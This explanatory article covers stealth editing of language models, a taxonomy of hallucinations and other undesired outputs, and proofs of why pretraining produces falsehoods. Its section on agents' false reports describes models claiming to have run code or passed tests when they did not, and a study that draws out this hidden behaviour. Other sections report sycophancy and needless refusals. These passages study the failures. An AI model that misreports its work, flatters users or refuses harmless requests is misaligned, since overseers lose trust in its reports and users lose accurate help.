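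To make many corrections at once, Sutton and colleagues add a small extra layer, called a jet-pack, and leave the existing neurons unchanged. Each correction has its own neuron in the jet-pack, so an engineer can undo one by deleting that neuron. The jet-pack also subtracts an average feature vector, computed from Wikipedia text, before it compares directions, which spreads the vectors out and makes them easier to tell apart.

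### How likely is another prompt to set off the edit?

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are usually close to perpendicular, so a narrow detector would rarely respond by chance. But a model's feature vectors are not random directions. They cluster, and the number of entries in each vector exaggerates how spread out they are. Sutton and colleagues therefore use a measure called intrinsic dimension, which depends on how often two prompts have similar vectors. For a collection of prompts with feature vectors distributed as $D$, it is

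$$n(D, \delta) = -1 - \log_2 P\left(\langle x - y, y \rangle \geq \delta\right)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the vectors of two prompts drawn independently. On the sphere, $\langle x - y, y \rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between them minus 1. For the detector, the relevant value is $\delta = 2\theta(\theta - 2)$, or about −0.02 with the threshold above. The condition then holds when the two vectors are within about 11.5 degrees of each other, which is twice the detector's range. Rearranging the definition, the chance that two random prompts are this close is $2^{-(1+n)}$. Each extra unit of $n$ halves it.

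The bound on false detections follows in a few lines. Let $q$ be the chance that a random prompt sets off the detector. Two independent prompts both do so with probability $q^2$. If both do, each vector is within 5.7 degrees of $\tau$, so they must be within 11.5 degrees of each other. It follows that $q^2$ can't exceed $2^{-(1+n)}$, and taking the square root gives

$$q \leq 2^{-\frac{1}{2}(1+n)}$$

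With $n = 19$, the chance of a false detection is at most $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Two random prompts would be within 11.5 degrees of each other only about once in a million pairs. The bound is much weaker than that because it has to hold for any prompt an engineer might edit, including one in the middle of a dense cluster. If the edited prompt were also drawn at random from the same collection, the average chance of a false detection would be at most one in a million.

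Real models come fairly close to this example. Sutton and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 16.7 in the jet-pack's version of GPT-J's layer 18, which gives a bound of about 1 in 460. Raising $\theta$ from 0.005 to 0.05 would make the detector accept angles up to about 18 degrees, and the worst-case rate at that threshold was around 10% or more in most layers of most models.

The bound applies to prompts drawn from a particular collection. An intrinsic dimension measured on varied Wikipedia sentences gives a bound on how often similar sentences will trigger the edit. A customer service chatbot that receives the same few questions in slightly different words would have more tightly clustered vectors and so a lower intrinsic dimension, which would make the bound weaker.

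### Testing the edits

Sutton and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. The first two are transformers, and Mamba uses a different mechanism in place of attention. They sampled 1,000 corrections from each dataset and inserted them one at a time, at layers spaced throughout each model. After each edit, they let the model generate up to 50 tokens. The edit succeeded if the first token matched the first token of the target and the whole target appeared in the text. The first-token rule excludes responses such as "Armenian, although he was a French politician", which contains "French" without giving it as the answer.

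The choice of layer made a large difference, and edits worked best about halfway through the model, where intrinsic dimension was highest. In early layers, intrinsic dimension was low and gradient descent generally had more trouble finding a working output vector. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the dataset set off a detector.

To look for side effects, they took the unedited model's responses to 500 other prompts and checked whether the edited model still assigned them similar probabilities. They compared the two models' perplexities on these responses. Perplexity rises as a model assigns a text lower probability, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

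| Model and layer | Perplexity ratio after one stealth edit | Perplexity ratio after one ROME edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, layer 17 | 1.0007 | 1.0363 |
| GPT-J, layer 18 | 1.0008 | 1.0680 |

ROME has a larger effect partly because it tries to change a fact and not just one response. Most of the small remaining change from a stealth edit in later layers came from removing the old neuron, which Sutton and colleagues showed by setting the neuron to zero without adding an edit. On a short test of science questions, GPT-J's score fell from 48.90% to 48.44% with the neuron at zero, and three edited versions also scored 48.44%.

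They also found almost no change on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions. This is weak evidence that the edit did little damage, because GPT-J scored only about 12.6% before the edit. Most of the questions have ten options, so a model that guessed would do nearly as well, and damage could barely lower the score.

Jet-packs with 1,000 or 4,000 corrections also had very low rates of false detection, except in Mamba's early layers, where many detectors responded to prompts belonging to other edits. With 10,000 corrections in a well-chosen layer, the success rate was 100% for GPT-J and Mamba and 99.83% for Llama. These success rates measure only whether the corrections interfere with one another, because Sutton and colleagues had left out every correction for which gradient descent found no working output vector. Between 0.02% and 0.08% of the 10,877 Multi-CounterFact prompts they had not used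 triggered a detector, and none of the Wikipedia test sentences did.

For sets this large, the measurements are the main evidence, because the theorem covers one detector at a time and the bounds for 10,000 detectors add up to far more than 1, which rules nothing out. The test prompts were mostly about unrelated subjects, and Sutton and colleagues did not measure how edits respond to rewordings, so it is unclear how often a close variant of an edited prompt would set off the detector, or whether the new response would suit that variant.

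### GRACE and Transformer-Patcher

An engineer could also correct known prompts without changing the model, by checking each prompt against a table of approved responses before the model runs. *Transformer-Patcher* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a table fails if the wording changes even slightly. A stealth edit also corrects particular prompts, but it tolerates small differences in the feature vector and is stored in the weights, so it is copied with the model.

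Transformer-Patcher adds new neurons to the last feed-forward layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. Huang and colleagues count each wrong token as a separate mistake and add one neuron for it, so a single hallucinating prompt may need several neurons. Training pushes each neuron to activate on its own mistake and stay inactive on a stored sample of other feature vectors, whereas Sutton and colleagues calculate their detector directly from one vector. Huang and colleagues chose the last layer because no later layer can cancel the correction. In their question-answering test on ZsRE, 99.87% of edits produced the desired answer. They also wanted edits to work on rephrased questions, which Sutton and colleagues did not attempt.

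GRACE, the method from *Aging with GRACE*, stores corrections in a separate list attached to one layer. Each entry has a key, which is the feature vector of a prompt that failed, a replacement vector and a radius. If a new prompt's vector is within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE substitutes the replacement vector. Otherwise, the layer works as usual. Sutton and colleagues object that this requires new program code and if-then steps that run poorly on the chips used for language models. They also show that GRACE's test is nearly the same as theirs. On a sphere of radius 1, a threshold of 0.005 in their test is equivalent to accepting any vector within a distance of 0.1.

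The main difference is that GRACE's radii can change. When a new correction falls near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE widens the radius to include it. When the answers differ, it shrinks the radius and adds a new key. Hartvigsen and colleagues stored 1,000 ZsRE corrections in 137 keys this way, and the model's score on its original questions, based on overlap with the expected answers, fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. In another test, they corrected a model that sorts US Supreme Court documents by topic, and its accuracy on older documents fell from 0.99 to 0.81. Sutton and colleagues expect such losses from edits that reach beyond one prompt. On Multi-CounterFact, where the prompts are largely unrelated, GRACE's radii never changed and its false detections were about as rare as the jet-pack's.

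The range of prompts an edit affects depends heavily on its settings. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) uses GRACE with an initial radius of 1.0, measured by cosine distance. If cosine distance has its usual definition of 1 minus the cosine, a new correction applies to any prompt whose vector is within 90 degrees of the key, unless another key is closer. The corresponding limit for a stealth edit is 5.7 degrees.

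## What kinds of undesired output do models produce?

It helps to sort undesired outputs by what they conflict with, such as the outside world, the prompt, the user's wishes or the record of what a program did, because the right target output for an edit depends on what is wrong with the response. If a model gives the wrong birthday, the target is the right date, but if it invents a bookshop, no description would be right, so the best target is probably a response saying that no such shop seems to exist.

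Tang and colleagues compared imagination and hallucination using ten types of hallucination. These include factual conflicts, unsupported details, bad citations and false transfer, where a model draws an analogy and then treats something true of one side as a fact about the other. They also include needless refusals and ignored instructions, although neither has to contain a false statement. Human raters considered only about a fifth of the unsupported content acceptable, and this share barely differed between types.

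### Invented facts, people and things

DeepSeek-V3 invented three birthdays for Adam Kalai, who is a real person. Models also invent people. In June 2026, Techdirt listed five people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. None of them exists. The site's articles were apparently AI-generated, and each one also made a false claim about a real organisation.

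A prompt can make this kind of error more likely by assuming something false or leaving out information that the answer requires. For *PS-HalluBench*, Chowdhury, Rahman and Li (2026) wrote 200 questions about electrical power networks and gave them to ten models that had no search, calculators or other tools. One question gives the voltages at the two ends of a line and asks which way the power flows. The voltages alone aren't enough to tell, because the direction depends on a difference in timing between the two ends that the question doesn't mention. The models responded correctly only 41% of the time when a question lacked essential information, and 55% of the time when it contained a false assumption.

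These averages include some small, old models. GPT-5.4, the best of the ten, scored 87.5% on each of the two question groups. The groups also contained some answerable questions and some with true assumptions.

### Invented references, quotations and court cases

Models can write convincing references to sources that don't exist because references follow a regular format. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, reports that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that don't exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court and the other side questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The request for a copy presumably named the case, so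 the model was continuing a text in which the case already existed. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

Invented citations are the most common hallucination in legal filings, but Social Science Space also lists false quotations and misrepresentations of real precedents. Retrieving documents before answering doesn't eliminate these errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that do this.

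False quotations can also start as summaries that look accurate. Willison, a software developer and blogger, reproduces a newspaper's correction about a remark it had attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. The remark was an AI-generated summary of his views that the AI had presented as a quotation. Even if such a summary were fair to his views, the quotation would be a hallucination because he never said the words.

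*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. These were more common in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. In the biomedical literature, Topaz and colleagues tried to verify 97.1 million references and identified 4,046 fabricated ones, or about one in 24,000, according to a summary by Tay, a university librarian. That average includes papers from before chatbots were common. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the rate in biomedical papers has risen more than twelvefold since 2023.

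### Contradictions, miscalculations and outdated answers

Some errors conflict with information in the prompt. One *PS-HalluBench* question lists the connections in a network with seven buses, the points where power lines meet, and asks which buses connect directly to bus 4. The models answered 30% of the network questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 70%. However, some of these questions named a standard test network and expected the model to remember its layout. The wrong answers therefore include both contradictions of the prompt and invented facts about a real network, and an engineer would need to separate them before choosing a remedy.

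Models can miscount or reason badly even when they have every fact they need, as when DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. On the numerical questions in *PS-HalluBench*, which included finding the best place in a network for a small generator, the models were right 31% of the time overall, and GPT-5.4 was right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy was lowest, at 22%, on questions about which parts of a network would exceed their safe limits, though GPT-5.4 got 62.5% of these right. A wrong answer there could come from a bad calculation or from misapplying the limit afterwards, and the grading doesn't distinguish the two. GPT-5.4 improved significantly when Chowdhury and colleagues connected it to a program that calculates power flows.

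A model can give an answer that was once right but is now outdated. A 2011 medical review concluded that larger studies were needed to determine whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. By 2019, an updated review supported a preventive effect but warned about resistant bacteria. A model that learned mainly from text written before 2019 could repeat the older conclusion. In testing, a model can also give the current answer and be marked wrong because the answer key is out of date.

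An invented software package, such as the "ecmwfr" that Llama 3.1 listed for Python, can later become real if someone registers the name.

### False reports by agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task by running programs and searching or editing files, and then reports on its work. Its report can be false about what it did even when everything it says about the outside world is true. For example, an agent might write that it ran some code and that the tests passed, although it ran nothing. That report would be false even if the code were correct.

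*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes how Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, claims to have run code when it has not. A different Chowdhury and colleagues had used an automated search to find prompts that made the model do this. The same kind of search found no prompt that made it lash out angrily at the user in roughly a million attempts, and none that made it recommend hard drugs in roughly 920,000.

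*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* then tested whether false claims of running code were closer to the model's existing behaviour than anger or drug recommendations were. The researchers trained the model on 500 examples of each behaviour while limiting the share of its parameters that training could change. At the 5% setting, the false claims scored 0.64 on their measure of how far the behaviour had emerged, while the other two scored zero. Before this training, the model had scored at most 1 out of 100 for any of the three on ordinary test prompts. A model may therefore almost never make these false claims in a routine test and still make them for particular prompts. The result doesn't measure how often agents make false reports in normal use.

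To catch a false report, someone needs a record of the agent's actions that doesn't come from the agent, because a false report can look exactly like a true one. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses a test environment that keeps such a record.

### Undesired outputs that are not hallucinations

**Needless refusal.** A model can refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. XSTest, a set of test prompts that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model can also abstain when it has enough information to answer. In *PS-HalluBench*, the ten models responded correctly to 78% of the answerable questions in the abstention group. The other 22% includes wrong answers as well as needless abstentions, so the models needlessly abstained on at most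 22% of these questions. Training a model to say "I don't know" more often could reduce hallucinations but increase needless abstentions.

**Agreement with a user's mistake.** Researchers call a model's tendency to side with the user sycophancy. It overlaps with hallucination when the model affirms something false, but the same model may answer correctly if the user doesn't express a view. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which the user kept insisting on a falsehood, such as that a square has five sides. The share of responses that affirmed the falsehood ranged from 0.08% to 12.3%, depending on the model. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement.

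Sycophancy is harder to identify when no fact settles the matter. Cheng (2026) found in *Science* that models responding to requests for personal advice affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. After discussing real conflicts with a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and more willing to keep using the model. MIT News reports that two weeks of a person's real conversations made four of five models more agreeable, and that a stored summary of the user had the largest effect. The same question can therefore get a more flattering response when the prompt includes such a summary.

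**Offensive text.** In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed outdated instructions it had put in the prompt, not the underlying model. If so, editing the model's weights would have been the wrong fix.

**Ignored instructions.** When DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays, it also ignored the instruction to answer only if it knew the date. A model can ignore an instruction without stating anything false, such as by writing a paragraph when the user asked for a table.

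Models can produce **repetitive or garbled text**. Always choosing the most probable token can make a model repeat itself. Garbled text sometimes has a cause outside the model. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT gave many users nonsense, and OpenAI traced the problem to software that made calculation errors on some of its chips.

A single token can also set off strange output. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings, which became known as glitch tokens, that GPT-3 could not repeat. When a user typed "SolidGoldMagikarp", ChatGPT responded as if the word were "distribute". The string was the username of a Reddit member who posted so often in a counting forum that the name became one token in the vocabulary. A developer builds the vocabulary before training the model and may use different text for each. If a token hardly ever appears in the model's training text, training barely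 moves its vector from its random starting values. The later layers then receive a vector that doesn't represent the string. Sander Land and Max Bartolo reported in 2024 that many other models had such undertrained tokens.

### How the mix has changed

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to see how much of the original effect remained, and called the finding expired if no more than a fifth was left.

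By September 2026, 22 findings about model weaknesses had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Miscounted letters and invented references were among the expired findings, while invented package names and errors about specialised subjects had weakened. The findings that expired did so after about 16 months on average, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more") (Gubailovsky, 2026). About 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

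The decline in invented references is especially large. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews, and 55% of its citations were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented citations, although some other models still did. The prompts had been public for years, so developers could have trained on similar ones, and the improvement might be smaller for other kinds of requests.

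Models flatter more in some ways but not in others. The tendency of a model's praise to follow the user's stated preference is one of the three findings that strengthened, but models now abandon a correct answer much less often when a user challenges it. *Low-Cost Assays* similarly found that whether a model holds its position under pressure depends on its generation, while how it does so depends more on the company that built it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface, but also found that one model's behaviour reversed completely between tests two months apart. The term "agreement" covers both giving in on facts and praising too readily, and models seem to have improved only on the first.

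Court decisions appear to show the opposite trend for invented references. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total in Charlotin's database at 712 in late December 2025, with about 90% of the decisions written that year. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and by 10 October it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill, which sells legal data. The database grew by about five cases a day between each count and the next, so the total was still rising quickly in 2026 but no longer accelerating.

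Queen and Zou estimate how likely a model is to invent references when someone asks for them. Charlotin counts decisions in which a court addressed invented references, and this count also depends on how many people use AI for filings and how many errors someone catches. It can therefore rise even if models improve a lot. Suppose that people prepare 10,000 filings with AI in one year and 5% contain an invented case, which makes 500 bad filings. If the rate falls to 0.5% but the number of filings rises to 200,000, there are 1,000. These numbers are hypothetical, since nobody knows how many filings involve AI.

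AI use has grown among some lawyers. Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is far too small to explain the court figures by itself. But most people in the database represented themselves, and the survey doesn't cover them.

Many people also don't use the newest models. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI response shown during an internet search. Someone who sees an AI response this way may not have chosen a model at all. It is hard to tell how common this is, because 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

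Courts can also take months to rule on a filing, so a decision in 2026 may concern text from an older model. The database includes false quotations and misrepresented precedents, which a model may still produce after it stops inventing whole cases, and a few decisions where nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Lawyers and judges may be catching more errors because they now know to look for them. The count therefore doesn't show whether the newest models invent fewer cases. Queen and Zou's test is better evidence of that, but it provides little evidence about the systems that litigants use.

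### Which errors could an edit target?

A target output is easy to write when the right response is always the same, but much harder when it depends on a document or on what an agent has just done. Even a good target may control only the start of a long response.

| Kind of output | What it conflicts with | Could an edit name a target output? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact about a real thing | The outside world | Yes, the true fact or an abstention |
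| Invented reference, quotation or court case | Publications, transcripts or court records | Yes for one specific source, but hardly for a whole literature review |
| Description of something that doesn't exist | The outside world, which contains no such thing | Yes, a statement that it doesn't seem to exist |
| Contradiction of a supplied document | The prompt | Only for that document and question |
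| Faulty counting or reasoning | Arithmetic or logic | Only for that particular problem |
| Outdated answer | The current state of the world | Yes, until the fact changes again |
| Invented software package | The official package index | Yes, one or more real packages |
| Agent's false report | The record of its actions | Not reliably, because the true report changes from run to run |
| Needless refusal | A legitimate request | Yes, a useful answer |
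| Agreement with a user's mistake | The facts, or a fair judgment | Yes for one conversation, but not for the general tendency |
| Offensive text | The developer's or user's standards | Yes for a known prompt, if the cause is in the weights |
| Ignored instruction | The instruction | Yes, if one fixed response would satisfy it |
| Repetitive or garbled text | The user's need for a readable response | Yes for a prompt with a glitch token, but not for a fault in the surrounding software |

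## Why does training on next words lead to false answers?

A pretrained model would still produce falsehoods even if developers could remove every falsehood from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of classifying statements as valid or false. Generating is at least as hard as classifying, because a model that generates only valid statements has in effect already separated them from false ones. The comparison lets us apply decades of statistical research on classification errors to language models.

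### Using a language model as a classifier

The simplest version of the proof has no prompts. As before, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of plausible statements, which consists of errors $\mathcal{E}$ and valid statements $\mathcal{V}$. Let $p$ be the probability distribution of the training text. The proof assumes that this text contains no errors, so $p(\mathcal{E}) = 0$. Let $\hat{p}$ be the distribution the model learned. The model's error rate, $\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$, is the probability that a statement sampled from the model is false.

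The classification task is a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are statements drawn from the training distribution, which are all valid, and half are errors drawn at random, each with the same probability. To take this test with a language model, we look up the probability $\hat{p}(x)$ that the model assigns to each statement $x$. We label the statement valid if that probability exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The share of items labelled wrongly is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The first theorem is

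$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration. If $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$, the gap between the total probability of those statements under the model and their total probability in the training text.

Suppose the only statements are the 365 possible claims about one person's birthday, and the model has no information about it. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so our classifier rejects every date. The classifier is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No statement is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364. The model's actual error rate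 is 364/365, and both round to 0.9973.

With prompts, the theorem becomes

$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

Here users send prompt $c$ with probability $\mu(c)$, and $\mathcal{V}_c$ and $\mathcal{E}_c$ are the sets of valid and false responses to it. The model's probability of giving response $r$ is $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$. Each test item now pairs a random prompt with either a response from the training distribution or a random false response to that prompt. The threshold is $1/\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|$, which depends on the prompt with the fewest false responses. For the prompt-response pairs where $\hat{p}(r \mid c)$ exceeds this threshold, $\delta$ is the absolute difference between their total probability under the model and under the training distribution.

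The middle term is small when a question has few valid responses and many wrong ones. For a birthday, the valid responses are the correct date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are wrong, so the term is 2/364, or about 0.005. For a true-or-false question the term is at least 1, which makes the bound useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. They also assume that the training data consist of ideal dialogues whose prompts resemble the users' prompts. They call this assumption unrealistic, but expect error rates to be higher when it fails.

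### Why the two error rates are linked

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. $K$ is the smallest number of false responses that any prompt has, and $k$ is the largest number of valid ones.

The classifier may accept a false response because the model gives it a probability above $1/K$. That response makes up at most $\mu(c)/2K$ of the test, since false responses share half of the test. But the model generates it with probability above $\mu(c)/K$. False responses above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

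The classifier may also reject valid responses because the model gives them too little probability. Suppose these responses make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. If $\delta$ is small, the model must also put about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Very little of this, at most $k/K$, can go to valid responses, because each prompt has at most $k$ of them and each gets at most $1/K$. The rest must go to false responses, so the model generates falsehoods at a rate of at least $0.30 - k/K - \delta$. As before, this is twice the classifier's 15% error rate, minus the two corrections.

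### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

Pretraining minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. Suppose we take a trained model, multiply the probability of everything in $T$ by a number $s$, and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The average penalty $L$ becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(T)\ln s + \ln\left(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(T)\right)$$

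The slope of the penalty at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(T) - p(T)$, and its absolute value is $\delta$. For example, if the model puts 0.6 of its probability above the threshold and the training text puts 0.7 there, the slope is −0.1, so raising $s$ slightly would reduce the penalty. Training pushes the model toward that adjustment until the gap closes. The same argument works with prompts if we rescale the responses to each prompt separately. A large $\delta$ at the end of pretraining would mean that training had stopped too early or that the network couldn't make even this simple adjustment.

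A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement, since even the model that knew nothing about the birthday had a $\delta$ of 0. Someone with access to the training data could estimate $\delta$ by drawing samples from the data and from the model, and comparing how many of each are above the threshold. The GPT-4 measurements are related evidence that pretrained models are calibrated, but they cover multiple-choice questions and don't measure $\delta$.

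The bound applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to text and ends with a small $\delta$, even if the method doesn't predict one word at a time. As Kalai and colleagues point out, people also produce one word at a time when they speak. The researchers attribute the errors to training a model to match the distribution of its training text, and next-word prediction is one way to do that.

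### Facts that follow no pattern

The harder the classification, the higher the bound. For spelling, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is low, so the bound is too. Both are high for birthdays, because knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model judge whether another person's is correct.

Kalai and colleagues describe such facts with a simplified model. Each prompt $c$ has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of every other prompt. The training text gives the correct answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise contains "I don't know", so it never contains a wrong answer.

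In the supplement to the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues observe that a trained model can't depend on a person's birthday if that date never appears in the training data. We can therefore treat the birthday as if it were picked at random after training. The classifier's expected error on this person is then one half, whichever dates it accepts. Doubling that error gives 1, so the share of false answers must be roughly the probability that a question's answer never appeared in the training data.

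We can't measure that probability directly, because it concerns facts missing from the data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the facts that appear exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions are about people mentioned only once, about 200 of the next 1,000 will probably be about people who weren't in the first 1,000. This is why we use the singleton rate, $\text{sr} = |S|/N$, where $S$ is the set of prompts answered exactly once in the training data and $N$ is the number of training examples. Examples that say "I don't know" count toward $N$ but not toward $S$.

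With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then satisfies

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $K$ is again the smallest number of false responses to any prompt, and the third term allows for chance variation in the training sample. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.005, and the guarantee depends heavily on the number of examples.

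| Training examples, $N$ | Allowance for chance | Guaranteed error rate, before subtracting $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The theorem proves less about models trained on less data, so the weak guarantees at the top of the table don't mean that these models make fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method whose error rate is at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c|\mathcal{E}_c| + 1) + 13/\sqrt{N}$, again with probability at least 99%. With 100 million examples, this bound is about 0.20. The method memorises every answer in the training data. For people whose answers are not in that data, it abstains at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. So for this idealised kind of fact, the singleton rate is close to the lowest error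 rate a calibrated model can achieve.

That method recalls every singleton and errs only on people whose birthdays weren't in its training data. The number of singletons therefore helps estimate how many facts are missing, but the singletons themselves needn't be the facts that the model gets wrong. A real network may also fail to retain a fact that appeared once in training, which would add errors that the bound doesn't count.

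Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem is narrower, because its rates are measured over mentions and questions rather than over all birthdays. The singleton rate is the share of mentions that belong to people mentioned only once. If 200 people are mentioned once and another 80 are mentioned ten times each, 71% of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 20% because they account for only 200 of the 1,000 mentions. The error rate is an average over questions, weighted by how often people ask them.

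Adding abstentions such as "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because they appear where the writers didn't know something or chose not to answer. A calibrated model reproduces these abstentions at about the same rate, but that rate isn't necessarily related to what the model itself hasn't learned.

A low singleton rate also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the bound only sets a minimum error rate. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, as expected, since capitals appear many times in the training data. But Kalai and colleagues note that publications also tend to appear repeatedly, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. By that reasoning, invented references should have been rare in early chatbots, but they were common. Something other than missing facts must have caused many of those errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that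 a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Poor models, hard problems and false training data

A model can be too limited to represent a pattern that is present in its training data. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a design common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word, so it assigns the same probabilities after both prompts. If the prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

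To express this generally, let $\mathcal{G}$ be all the classifiers we could make from one family of models by changing the weights and the threshold. Let $\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ be the error rate of the best of them. When each question has one right answer among at least $C$ choices, and abstaining isn't an option,

$$\text{err} \geq 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}(\mathcal{G})$$

The best trigram classifier in this example does no better than chance, so with two choices the bound is 2 × ½ × ½, or one half. This formula has no $\delta$, so a model can't avoid these errors by being poorly calibrated.

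In a recent example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Kalai and colleagues found that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7. The letters inside the word's longer tokens, EEP and SEE, are not separate parts of the input. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, counts letters reliably. It first spells the word one letter at a time, then checks each letter against D. Its final answer then depends on a list of separate letters, which is much easier to count. If V3 and R1 learned from similar data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, missing information can't explain V3's error.

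Other questions are hard for any computer. Suppose a prompt asks a model to decrypt a message that someone has encrypted with a secure system, and the model doesn't have the key. The prompt determines the right answer, but no efficient program can find it. Kalai and colleagues show that the model then gives a wrong decryption with a probability of at least

$$1 - \beta - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{M}| - 1} - \delta$$

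where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible messages and $\beta$ measures how much better than chance a classifier can tell correct decryptions from incorrect ones. For a secure system, $\beta$ is close to 0, so a calibrated model is almost always wrong. It could avoid this by abstaining, but more examples of decrypted messages wouldn't help.

The paper has no separate theorem for the remaining causes. One is that a prompt can differ from anything common in the training text. For example, some models may wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier because the question is unusual. Unusual prompts may also partly explain letter-counting errors, though R1's success suggests that the way V3 represents words matters more. Another cause is that real training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. Post-training reduces some of these errors, such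 as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

These causes have different remedies. Adding the missing birthday to the training data might correct a birthday error, but the trigram model would need a different design, and the decryption model would need the key.

### A test of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the share of facts that appear once in the training data, which they called the "monofact rate". They did this by repeating facts a random number of times, using a distribution in which a few facts appear very often and many appear rarely.

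The first experiments used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The training data were film facts from the database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 facts and then generated 10,000 of its own. A generated fact counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true facts. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated facts that were hallucinations rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

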